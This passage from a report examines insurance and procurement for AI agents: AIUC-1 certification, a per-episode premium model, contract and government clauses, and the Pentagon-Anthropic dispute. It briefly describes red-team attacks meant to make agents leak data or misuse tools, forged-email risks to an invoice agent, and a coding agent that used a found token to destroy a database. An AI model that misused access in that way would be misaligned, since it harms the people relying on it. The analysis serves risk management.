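| Technical condition | Certification against AIUC's own standard | A technical review of each system |
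| Who backs the policies | Established insurers | Lloyd's underwriters, including Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex |
| Published premium | None | None |

Older products insure a vendor's promise about how its model will perform. The reinsurer Munich Re has backed such guarantees since 2018, paying if a model falls short of the accuracy its vendor promised. Armilla worked with Lloyd's on a performance warranty, according to GARP, an association of risk professionals. Trout and colleagues expect these narrower products to become a smaller part of the market.

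Other sellers have since entered the market. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability cover for small US businesses in March 2026, according to Insure Your Agent, an unsigned website. Testudo, a start-up, focuses on covering lawsuits over companies' use of generative AI.

### How ElevenLabs insured its voice agents

ElevenLabs sells a platform for voice agents that handle customer support, sales and scheduling. On February 11, 2026, it announced that it was the first company with insurance for such agents under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1.

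Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, describes the process for ElevenLabs, his employer. The standard has 51 requirements and 130 specific controls. Half the controls are mandatory, and the rest depend on what the agent does. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks and has four stages:

1. AIUC's process establishes what the agent does and identifies missing safeguards.
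2. The company fixes the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the working system, for instance by trying to make it leak data or misuse its tools.
4. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate.

ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says the results confirmed that the agents were robust, but gives no pass rate. Even if they had passed every test, and the tests were independent and equally hard, that would show with 95% confidence only that they fail in fewer than about one in 1,900 such attacks. Most callers aren't attackers, so the agents could do much better in everyday use, but they could also fail in ways that nobody tested.

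The insurance covers financial losses from false statements and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarizes an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. It might cover the loss if a voice agent invented a refund policy, as Air Canada's chatbot did. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't specify the insurer, limit, premium or any exclusions, so a customer would need to see the policy to know how much protection it gives.

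ElevenLabs invites customers to certify their own agents and says that building on its platform meets up to 75% of the requirements. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified an agent that answers inquiries around the clock. Certification took four weeks, and setting up the tests required less than two hours of engineering time. That is a light burden for the customer, though the figures come from ElevenLabs, which sells the platform. A customer also needs to know whose losses the policy covers.

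### Conditions that affect autonomy

Several of AIUC-1's requirements restrict what an agent can access and do. According to Limebear, they limit the data it can reach, guard against unauthorized actions and restrict unsafe tool calls. An update in the second quarter of 2026 added provisions for agents to connect only to approved tool servers (programs that give agents access to outside software) and for companies to authorize, check and log tool calls, according to MCP Shield.

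Insurers also require companies to log the agent's activity, plan for failures and send high-risk outputs to a person. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body with its own AI standard, also mentions human review of flagged outputs. This review is closer to escalation than to a fixed checkpoint, because a person sees only the cases that the system flags.

An invoice agent run this way might pay known suppliers by itself, log each payment and pass invoices with new bank details to a clerk. It would have fewer permissions than an unrestricted agent, but it could still pay most bills without being asked.

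Certification lasts a year and requires new technical tests every quarter and a full audit annually. Regular tests matter because a model update can change an agent's behavior between renewals. Because the agent has to keep passing, the vendor also has a reason to think about safety before adding a tool.

AIUC says the cost and availability of cover are "tied directly to audit results", according to a statement carried by Insurance Journal. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates financial incentives to reduce risk, and that insurers can often make companies take particular steps to get certified. Armilla's underwriters also base the price of each policy on a technical review. Neither company has published how much a given safeguard lowers the premium.

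A discount for safety might not reward lower autonomy. An insurer could charge less for an agent that keeps deleted files for 30 days, even if nobody approves its deletions. Insurers in other fields offer large discounts for safeguards. Trout and colleagues cite price differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance, depending on engineers' safety reports, and discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance for excellent security.

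The certificate's value depends on how strict the process is. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The vendor decides which agent to certify and picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

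AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. That incentive is stronger the more of each loss AIUC bears. If its partner insurers pay nearly everything, AIUC would suffer mainly by losing their support later. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, data and model version the audit covered, since a certificate for one version of an agent may not apply to the version they use.

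### Pricing one task at a time

Xu and colleagues propose a more precise way to set premiums. They argue that an insurer can't price an agent from its model alone, because the same action can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. Their insured unit is an episode, which consists of one customer's task and a record, or trace, of everything the agent did and the assets it put at risk.

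Their method works in five steps:

1. Give each action an irreversibility score from 0 to 1. Reading a file scores 0, sending an email 0.80, making a payment 0.90 and permanently deleting data 1.
2. Multiply that score by a weighted sum of four others: how widely the action could do damage, how uncertain the agent is, when the action comes in the task, and how clearly the logs could show that the agent caused a loss.
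3. Combine the actions into one risk score, *R*, giving 60% of the weight to the average and 40% to the most dangerous actions.
4. Convert *R* into the probability of a claim, and multiply it by the expected insured loss after deductibles, limits and other contract terms.
5. Add a margin and an extra charge for very large losses to get the premium.

Because the second step is a multiplication, reading a file always scores zero, no matter how uncertain the agent is. Fixed rules rather than an AI model assign all the scores, so a customer or claims adjuster can check them.

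For the fourth step, let *p* be the probability of a claim, *v* a discount for losses that would be hard to trace to the agent, *ρ* the share the customer keeps, *S* the size of the loss, *D* the deductible and *C* the limit. The expected claim is

*L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]*

where *E* means the average over possible losses. The premium is then

*P = (1 + θ)L + λ × CVaR₉₅*

Here *θ* is the insurer's margin, *CVaR₉₅* is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and *λ* determines how much the insurer charges for that risk.

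In an example from Xu and colleagues, a coding agent repairs a date error and then changes a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions, such as reading files and running tests, score zero. The repair scores 0.081. The database change scores 0.621 because the agent overwrites live records without a trial run. The average of the ten scores is 0.070, so *R* is 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621, or 0.290.

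Their formula turns this into a 22.1% chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the average of the worst 5% of losses is $18,327. Adding a 5% margin on the expected loss, 30% of that worst-case average and a $50 fee brings the premium to $12,324.

Few customers would pay that much to insure a single database change. The method would also stop the agent before it made the change if the policy required intervention for hard-to-reverse actions with an estimated chance of loss above 15%.

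The customer could instead make the change easier to undo, which would make the agent much cheaper to insure without reducing its autonomy. Suppose the change's irreversibility score dropped from 0.90 to 0.20, the score for a database insert that the customer can roll back. Under the same formula, the chance of a loss would fall to about 7% and the expected loss to about $2,040.

### How well the method worked

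Xu and colleagues first tested the method on 25,000 simulated episodes. A flat premium for everyone using the same product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode. Their method reduced the error to $569. Flat pricing also made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers paid up to $55,000 too little. Customers who overpay have a reason to leave, and if they do, the premium rises for those who remain.

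Better prices alone didn't prevent any losses, so the study also tested controls on traces of 1,000 real coding tasks. Intervening whenever the expected savings exceeded the cost meant intervening in 18.8% of episodes, and it cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. Stopping every deletion, database action or financial action meant intervening in 25.7% of episodes and left that average at about $5,000.

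Controls also made more of the simulated episodes worth insuring. When insurers had to charge heavily for the risk of very large losses, 51.5% of episodes were worth covering without intervention, compared with 67.5% when the best control was chosen for each episode. As in the invoice example, selective review can make more automation worthwhile.

These results depend heavily on assumptions. In the simulation, Xu and colleagues gave each episode a hidden chance of failure and then generated the agent's actions from it, so the actions were bound to reveal a lot about the risk. Real behavior was less informative. Given a failed coding task and a successful one, the risk score would rank the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

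The 1,000 traces came from real agents, but the customers and dollar losses were hypothetical. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but doesn't show that a failure would cost what the model predicts. Only 41 of the real traces were assigned a financial customer, so they provide little evidence about an agent that pays bills.

The 72% figure also assumes that intervention works. For each type of customer, the method assumes a control would prevent a fixed share of the expected loss. If the control is a tired person who stops only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, the benefit could be far smaller. Xu and colleagues present their figures as a way to compare policies, not as rates an insurer should charge.

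### Why a narrow job is easier to insure

Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent with a defined role can be insurable, while an unrestricted general-purpose agent is not. A defined role fixes the kind of task, the tools and permissions, and the maximum length of the work. Their examples include translation, coding and compliance checks.

Part of the reason is statistical: to price an episode, an insurer has to learn how each feature of the agent's work affects losses. The number of past episodes it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. An invoice agent with three tools and a limit of 20 steps has at most 60 combinations of tool and step, while an agent with 100 tools and a limit of 1,000 steps has up to 100,000. If the agent can also find new tools and pursue new goals, the insurer has no fixed list to start from.

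The other reason is that a policy has to specify which activities it covers. If an invoice agent pays a false bill, an adjuster can compare the payment with the agent's permitted job. If someone told a general assistant to "improve the business" and it bought shares, the insurer and the policyholder could argue about whether the purchase was part of its work.

An insurer could still cover a general-purpose agent by charging a high premium and setting a low limit, but Xu and colleagues' point is that it couldn't use comparable experience to justify the price. Even a narrow role may not provide that experience for long, because traces from an old model can be a poor guide to a new model's errors.

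Their argument supports limiting what an agent can reach more than limiting how long it works alone. A company could split one powerful assistant into separate agents for invoices, customer questions and software repairs, each with its own tools. All three could run unattended, and an insurer could price each separately. But one general agent might be more useful, and the company would have to weigh that against the cost of insuring it.

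### A plan for a larger market

To deal with fast-changing models, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout and colleagues, July 2026) instead proposes that insurers rely less on past claims and more on current tests. Performance tests would estimate how often an agent fails in normal use, and deliberate attacks would show how badly it could fail. Insurers would multiply the likely cost of a failure by its probability and the amount of use, then adjust for the system's design, its industry and the risk of many claims at once.

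The paper's plan for the whole industry calls for shared incident data, disaster models, standards, clear policy wording, better screening of customers, test-based pricing, continuous monitoring and faster investigation of claims. Trout and colleagues believe that with these in place, large companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for agents by 2030. They describe current policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow, with limits of no more than $50 million.

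They propose that insurers ask customers about the agent's autonomy, including whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has and how open-ended its task is. Insurers should also ask how often people override the agent, which could reveal whether reviewers are paying attention. If a clerk had approved 10,000 payments and refused none, the agent might be very good, or the clerk might not be checking the payments.

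They also mention a "rule of two" for permissions, under which an agent should be able to do at most two of three risky things: read material from untrusted sources, access private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. The invoice agent does all three, because it reads suppliers' emails, sees the company's accounts and sends payments. To follow the rule, the company could have one agent extract details from emails and another make payments, with a strict check on what passes between them. That would make a forged email less dangerous without requiring a clerk to approve every bill.

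Trout and colleagues want model vendors and cloud companies to eventually give insurers data on how agents use tools and whether human checkpoints work as designed. An insurer could then notice that a customer service agent had begun giving financial advice, and raise the premium or ask for new safeguards. Customers would have to accept more monitoring in return for cover that matched their actual use.

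They also advise insurers to exclude losses from failures in the underlying model, to avoid thousands of claims from one fault. Because vendors cap their liability, a deployer might then recover little from anyone. The exclusion would also be hard to apply, because an adjuster would need detailed logs to distinguish a model's error from a mistake in the deployer's setup.

The paper has conflicts of interest beyond its lead author's job at AIUC, since Kvist is a co-author and much of the plan would create demand for AIUC's services. The paper discloses this when it compares AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks. It finds that AIUC-1 is the only one that requires minimum test scores, but is also more rigid and burdensome than broader standards.

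The paper's estimate that insurers could add about $200 billion to the US economy over a decade warrants more caution. AIUC took an International Monetary Fund forecast, changed one score to represent better or worse preparation for AI, and scaled the forecast in proportion. The calculation assumes that insurance would improve preparation, so it provides no evidence that insurance would do so.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

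Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can reduce risk, sometimes better than governments can. Insurers collect information about many accidents and lose money when they misjudge a precaution. They can charge careful customers less, refuse careless ones, give safety advice and require particular safeguards as a condition of cover. On this view, insurance need not make people careless, because moral hazard gives insurers a reason to supervise their customers.

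For example, insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire risks. Trout and colleagues also describe a project that used malpractice claims to improve anesthesia. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices, and deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better drugs and equipment may explain some of that fall, but the project shows how people can use claims to identify which precautions are worth taking.

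Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) are much more skeptical, arguing in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers often lack the information or incentive to improve safety. If an insurer pays for research into safer agents, its competitors can use the results. If it requires an expensive safeguard, a customer may choose an insurer that asks for less. Insurers also have little reason to prevent harm that never leads to a claim.

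Cyber insurance provides evidence for both sides. Insurers eventually agreed on basic requirements such as multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity. But Trout and colleagues think that competition for customers delayed this agreement and that earlier action could have reduced the surge in ransomware claims in 2020 and 2021. Criminals may also be more willing to attack companies whose insurers will pay a ransom.

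Trout and colleagues point to differences between cyber insurers as evidence that good supervision works. They divided 20 large insurer groups into quarters by loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims and related costs. The gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They attribute part of this to better screening and security requirements.

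However, sorting insurers by their results will always produce a gap between the best and the worst, and some of it will be luck. Screening can also improve an insurer's results without making anyone safer, because a careless company that the insurer rejects can buy cover from another, which then carries the risk.

A survey of German businesses comes closer to measuring prevention. Trout and colleagues report that cyber losses at insured companies grew by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have helped limit losses, but companies that buy insurance may already take security more seriously. A stronger test would compare similar companies before and after their insurers introduced a new requirement.

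Insurers of AI agents may find it easier to check safeguards than insurers of many other risks, because they can test software repeatedly and read its logs. But competition may make it hard to keep standards high. A vendor that fails AIUC-1 could look for an insurer with an easier review, and a new insurer may be reluctant to turn customers away. Trout and colleagues therefore ask reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to press for minimum safeguards across the market. Their survey evidence suggests that many businesses need better safeguards. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

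## Do business and government buyers ask for less autonomy or more?

Large buyers mostly ask for control over an agent, not for a particular level of autonomy. Their security staff and lawyers want logs, limits on access and a way to shut the agent off, while their managers want it to finish as much work as possible without help. In 2026, the Pentagon also pressed a vendor to drop its limits on how customers could use its models.

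### Buying the invoice agent

Suppose a manufacturer with 20,000 employees wants to buy the invoice agent. The finance department chooses a product, and the security team sends the vendor a questionnaire about where it stores data, who can see it and how quickly the vendor reports a breach. For an agent, the team would also need to ask which systems the agent can change and how much damage someone could do with each of its logins. PocketOS might have kept its database if anyone had asked how much damage someone could do with the token its coding agent found.

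Vendors' standard terms usually leave nearly all the losses with the customer. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* collects recent examples. Docker, whose tools package and run software, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, whether or not the action was "authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". It also requires customers to defend it against third parties' claims over agents' actions. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, makes customers responsible for reviewing and approving what its agents do. As PromptArmor reads the terms, a customer that fails to do this may have to indemnify Splunk. PromptArmor sells alerts about changes to vendors' terms, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming, but the clauses it quotes are clear.

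In Splunk's case, the seller rather than the buyer asks for human approval. The clause protects Splunk whether or not its customers comply, but it also gives them a reason to keep a person involved.

The company might then run a pilot in which the agent processes 2,000 invoices and a clerk approves each payment. At the earlier error rate of 0.1%, the agent would make about two mistakes, with a 14% chance of making none. The company therefore can't tell from an error-free pilot whether the agent can safely process 120,000 invoices a year without supervision. A pilot is more useful for finding common problems, such as invoices the agent can't read.

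If the pilot goes well, the manufacturer and the vendor negotiate the liability cap and the insurance the vendor must carry. A certificate of insurance may not show whether the vendor's policy excludes AI, so the manufacturer would have to ask for the policy wording.

Finally, the IT department decides what the agent can reach. It could let the agent prepare payments but not release them, or open a separate bank account for it with a $20,000 daily limit. The vendor doesn't have to agree to either restriction, so even a small company that can't change the contract can limit an agent this way.

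### What financial rules add

Banks and insurers in the EU have more leverage over contracts because the law requires certain terms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers. When a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and the supplier must report developments that could seriously affect the service. The firm also needs an exit plan and a transition period. Firms can't lawfully buy such a service from a supplier that refuses these terms, so a small bank can get terms that a large manufacturer might not.

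DORA doesn't require a person to approve an agent's actions. A bank could let an agent release customers' payments all night and still comply. But the bank would have to be able to keep making payments if the vendor failed, so it has a reason to keep some staff who know how to do the work.

US regulators rely more on guidance. In June 2023, the three main federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on suppliers that advises banks to consider audit rights, the supplier's insurance, and whether any liability cap is in proportion to the loss the bank might suffer. A $12,000 cap would be hard to defend on that basis if the agent could misdirect $80,000 in one payment. A bank can still sign such a contract, but its examiners may ask it to explain the decision.

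The regulators also have guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money by relying on a faulty model. They replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI from the new version because the technology was changing so quickly. Banks therefore have to apply general risk management principles to agents, and they may reasonably differ on how much of an agent's work a person should check.

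### Banks that keep other people's agents out

Banks also have to deal with agents they didn't buy. A customer can give an agent a username and password and ask it to pay bills through the bank's website. *Scoop: Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents from its platforms and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Bank executives told Mills they struggled to determine whether a customer had authorized an agent's actions. Most of the sources were unnamed. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

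According to Mills, most banks have authorized read-only access or are moving toward it. An agent with this access could warn a customer about a low balance but couldn't move money to fix it. Banks already give budgeting apps such as Quicken similar access. Read-only access limits an outside agent more than an approval prompt does, because the customer can't override it by clicking "yes".

Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, allows agents on certain conditions. Under its *Terms of use*, an agent must identify itself at all times, "clearly and deterministically label all agentic traffic", and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. Chase can block any agent at its sole discretion. The user is responsible for the agent's errors, even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it".

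PromptArmor objects that no one can guarantee that a language model will answer truthfully every time. That is a fair criticism of the rule about answering questions, but the labeling rule is easier to meet because ordinary software around the model can attach the same label to every request.

Chase may not always be able to enforce the clause on errors against its customers. Federal law limits what consumers owe for electronic transfers they didn't authorize, and a contract can't waive that protection. But a transfer generally counts as authorized if the customer gave the login to the person who made it, and it's unsettled whether that exception covers software. If an agent with a customer's password sent $5,000 to the wrong account, the bank couldn't be sure who would bear the loss, a problem it can avoid by keeping the agent out.

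Other platforms have both commercial and security reasons to block agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped in customers' accounts while disguised as an ordinary browser. Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools and earns money from advertisements that an agent might ignore.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

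Most buyers that want to limit an agent can do so themselves, but buyers need the vendor's cooperation to do something the vendor's rules forbid.

In February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of people in the United States. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI systems weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own, and that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

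The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using Claude for either purpose, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful military operations could go ahead. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Anthropic's terms would therefore have ruled out some weapons that the policy allows.

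President Trump then directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement allowed all lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. The challenge to the designation went to the D.C. Circuit, the only court where the statute behind it allows such challenges. On September 25, two of the three judges upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of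 War* (2026).

The statute lets an agency exclude a supplier if doing so is necessary to protect national security and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. It defines the risk as someone sabotaging or otherwise manipulating a technology to disrupt its use, among other things. The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude as well as writing them into contracts. These had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation that was under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon couldn't be certain Claude would work when needed.

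The judges rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because they found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Henderson dissented. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) still expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

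The Pentagon found another supplier but didn't get Anthropic to change its terms. The consequences of Anthropic's refusal may still influence other vendors. The exclusion can also apply to contractors that use Claude in their Pentagon work, and Nolan notes that Anthropic has warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

### The government's standard clause

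Civilian agencies buy AI under M-25-22, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It directs agencies to prevent vendors from training models on government data without consent, to avoid depending on one vendor, and to keep testing what they buy. It also encourages contracts that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. Without such notice, a vendor could add an agent to software that an agency had approved as a chatbot.

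The memorandum exempts some common commercial products. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, one test is whether the AI is part of a product with substantial other uses. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires suitable human oversight for high-impact uses, such as decisions about someone's benefits. A third, from December 2025, covers the truthfulness and political neutrality of language models and has little to do with autonomy.

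The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has tried to turn these policies into a standard clause. It released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as background to the draft, which contained a demand very similar to the Pentagon's. Vendors would have had to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and the systems could not have refused a request because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

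The same draft required vendors to give agencies a way for people to oversee an agent and intervene. The agent would have had to summarize its intermediate steps and decision points and list the sources it used. GSA asked for more supervision by government staff and fewer restrictions by vendors. Under those terms, an agency could have run an agent at any autonomy level the law allowed.

| Subject | March draft | Later change |
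|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Any lawful government purpose | The June draft limited use to the purposes in the contract or order |
| Refusals | None based on a vendor's discretionary policies | The June draft dropped this rule |
| Suspension | The government could suspend use until the vendor fixed performance problems | Under the final clause, it can suspend use at any time |
| Cost of removing a system | The contractor owed reasonable costs if it lost the contract for breaking "unbiased AI principles" | The final clause caps these costs at 25% of the affected order |
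| AI the contractor uses internally | The contractor had to disclose any AI it used for the contract | The final clause generally applies only when the government is buying the AI |

Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* describes the first two changes, which removed what the firm had called some of contractors' most significant practical concerns. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the June draft gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before losing a contract for cause. At least in that draft, then, vendors kept their usage policies in ordinary civilian contracts, while Anthropic alone couldn't keep both its policies and its Pentagon business.

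Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that industry objections continued over the summer, with Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that objected to the June version of the clause. Their complaints included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles", a phrase that GSA then mostly removed.

GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on October 19, and formal rulemaking will follow. The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, says the clause explicitly covers agents and overrides conflicting vendor terms. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government can run its own automated tests on a model for safety and other qualities. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that weakens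 a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or worsens its performance.

An unattended agent that pays 120,000 invoices a year for an agency could make about 2,300 payments in a week, before anyone told the agency that an update had made the agent less cautious. The right to suspend use helps only once someone notices the problem, so a chance to test a new model before it replaces the old one is more useful than notice afterwards. In its March draft, GSA asked for reasonable efforts to provide 30 days of access to both models before a major change, and 15 days before a minor one.

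Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to copy this combination of notice, early access and their own tests, but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. Some GSA contractors also lack that power. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The March draft would have made the company responsible for its AI supplier's compliance, although it couldn't negotiate its click-through agreement with that supplier.

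The final clause reduces this problem by requiring "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors and by binding only those that handle government data. But the small company is still responsible for implementing the clause. If its supplier won't provide logs or early access to a new model, the company may have to restrict its own agent or find another supplier.

### What the government's terms do about losses

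Government buyers also get different liability terms, partly because federal agencies can't spend money that Congress hasn't provided and so generally can't promise to cover another party's unlimited future losses. A version of Anthropic's business terms written for government customers, from before the Pentagon dispute, therefore drops the requirement that federal agencies indemnify Anthropic. If an agency broke Anthropic's usage rules and a third party sued Anthropic over the result, Anthropic couldn't require the agency to cover the costs, as it could with a business customer.

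In the government version, Anthropic also promises that its services are designed to operate in line with their published model cards, which describe each model's abilities and limits, and that the services' overall security won't materially decrease. It can't impose a new usage policy in the middle of an order unless the customer buys more services or the law requires the change.

But when an agent makes a mistake, the terms apply the same liability cap, exclusion of lost data and narrow indemnity as Anthropic's ordinary business terms. GSA's March draft wouldn't have changed this, because it didn't address who pays for an agent's mistakes, apart from the cost of removing a failed system. It also didn't require vendors to carry insurance. A federal agency using the invoice agent would have much the same reason to supervise it as the manufacturer does.

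The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI have a similar gap. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, with a full set of clauses for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The full set closely follows the EU's AI Act and requires the supplier to build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding its output or stopping it.

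Public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses, and must add their own terms on liability and payment. A city that bought an agent to assess housing applications could use the clauses to demand logs and a stop button, which suppliers of high-risk systems will need to provide under the AI Act anyway. The clauses would help the city less in recovering money from the supplier after a wrong decision.

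### Paying for finished work

Pricing can encourage more autonomy even as lawyers negotiate controls. Software companies have traditionally charged for each user, but a customer that replaces staff with agents needs fewer user accounts. Some vendors now charge for each completed task instead. In 2025, the customer service company Intercom charged 99 cents for each conversation its agent resolved. Sierra, which also sells customer service agents, generally charged nothing when its agent had to pass a customer to a person.

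Such pricing protects buyers from paying for an agent that doesn't work, but the vendor earns less whenever the agent asks for help. Suppose a vendor charges $1 per resolved question, and each one saves the deployer $4 of staff time. The vendor then adjusts the agent to resolve another 10,000 questions a year without a person, and earns $10,000 more. If 1,000 of those answers are wrong and each costs the deployer $50, the deployer saves $40,000 of staff time but pays $10,000 in fees and loses $50,000 to errors, which leaves it $20,000 worse off.

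Refunding the fee for each wrong answer would barely help, because the vendor would still earn $9,000 more than before. It would lose money on the change only if it also had to pay more than $9 for each wrong answer. A buyer that wants to pay by the task should therefore negotiate the cost of errors along with the price.

The contract's definition of a completed task also matters, because a task done wrongly can still count as complete. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer helped or left without asking for more. By that definition, Jake Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot might well have counted as resolved, because he believed the wrong information it gave him about refunds. An agent paid per invoice would present the same problem, since a payment to a fraudster looks complete until the real supplier complains.

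Savings on staff are the larger attraction for many buyers. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents and would add $40 million to that year's profit. In 2025, its chief executive said that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna had wanted more autonomy but settled for somewhat less, more because of unhappy customers than because of lawsuits.

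Competition between vendors pushes in the same direction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all added automatic review to their coding agents within a few months of each other. Users' fatigue with approval prompts may explain the timing, but a vendor that kept interrupting its customers after its rivals stopped would also have risked losing them.

### When a demand changes the product

Most of the controls that buyers get apply only to them. When the manufacturer gives its invoice agent a $20,000 daily limit, this doesn't change the agent itself or affect the vendor's other customers. A bank that blocks outside agents restricts every account holder who uses one, but it doesn't change the agents or affect users who have no account there.

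Vendors sometimes build a control into a product because business customers want it. Claude Code, for example, lets a company's administrators forbid the mode that skips all permission checks. Many customers have this control, but it lowers autonomy only where an administrator uses it.

The clearest case of a vendor changing a model for particular buyers led to fewer restrictions. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. It said it had built the models in response to the agencies' feedback and that they refused less often when working with classified material. Several months later, however, Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions.

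Business customers have had less success slowing a change. When Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code, most enterprise customers got a delay of at most about three months.

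## What happened when carmakers had to take or refuse liability for self-driving?

Tesla sells self-driving features widely and holds the driver responsible, but in 2025 a jury ordered it to pay $243 million over one crash. Mercedes-Benz accepted responsibility for a more autonomous system that worked only in narrow conditions, and has since dropped the system from its latest models. Waymo, whose taxis have no driver to hold responsible, has kept expanding. Liability probably influenced all three products, but cost, regulation and technical ability seem to have had more effect on what reached the market.

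### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere a person could). The products on the road that raise the hardest liability questions are at levels 2 to 4:

- **Level 2:** the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and step in without waiting for a warning.
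- **Level 3:** the car watches the road while the system is on. The driver may look away, but must take over when the car asks.
- **Level 4:** the car drives without anyone ready to take over, though only in certain areas or conditions. If it can't go on, it has to reach a safe stop by itself.

Like Feng and colleagues' levels for AI agents, the levels for cars rank the person's role rather than the machine's skill. A level 2 car may handle city intersections while a level 3 car manages only highway traffic jams. Courts and legislatures, not the levels, decide who pays after a crash, though they give great weight to what the driver was supposed to be doing.

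| | Tesla | Mercedes Drive Pilot | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Who watches the road | The driver, always | The car, until it asks the driver to take over | The car |
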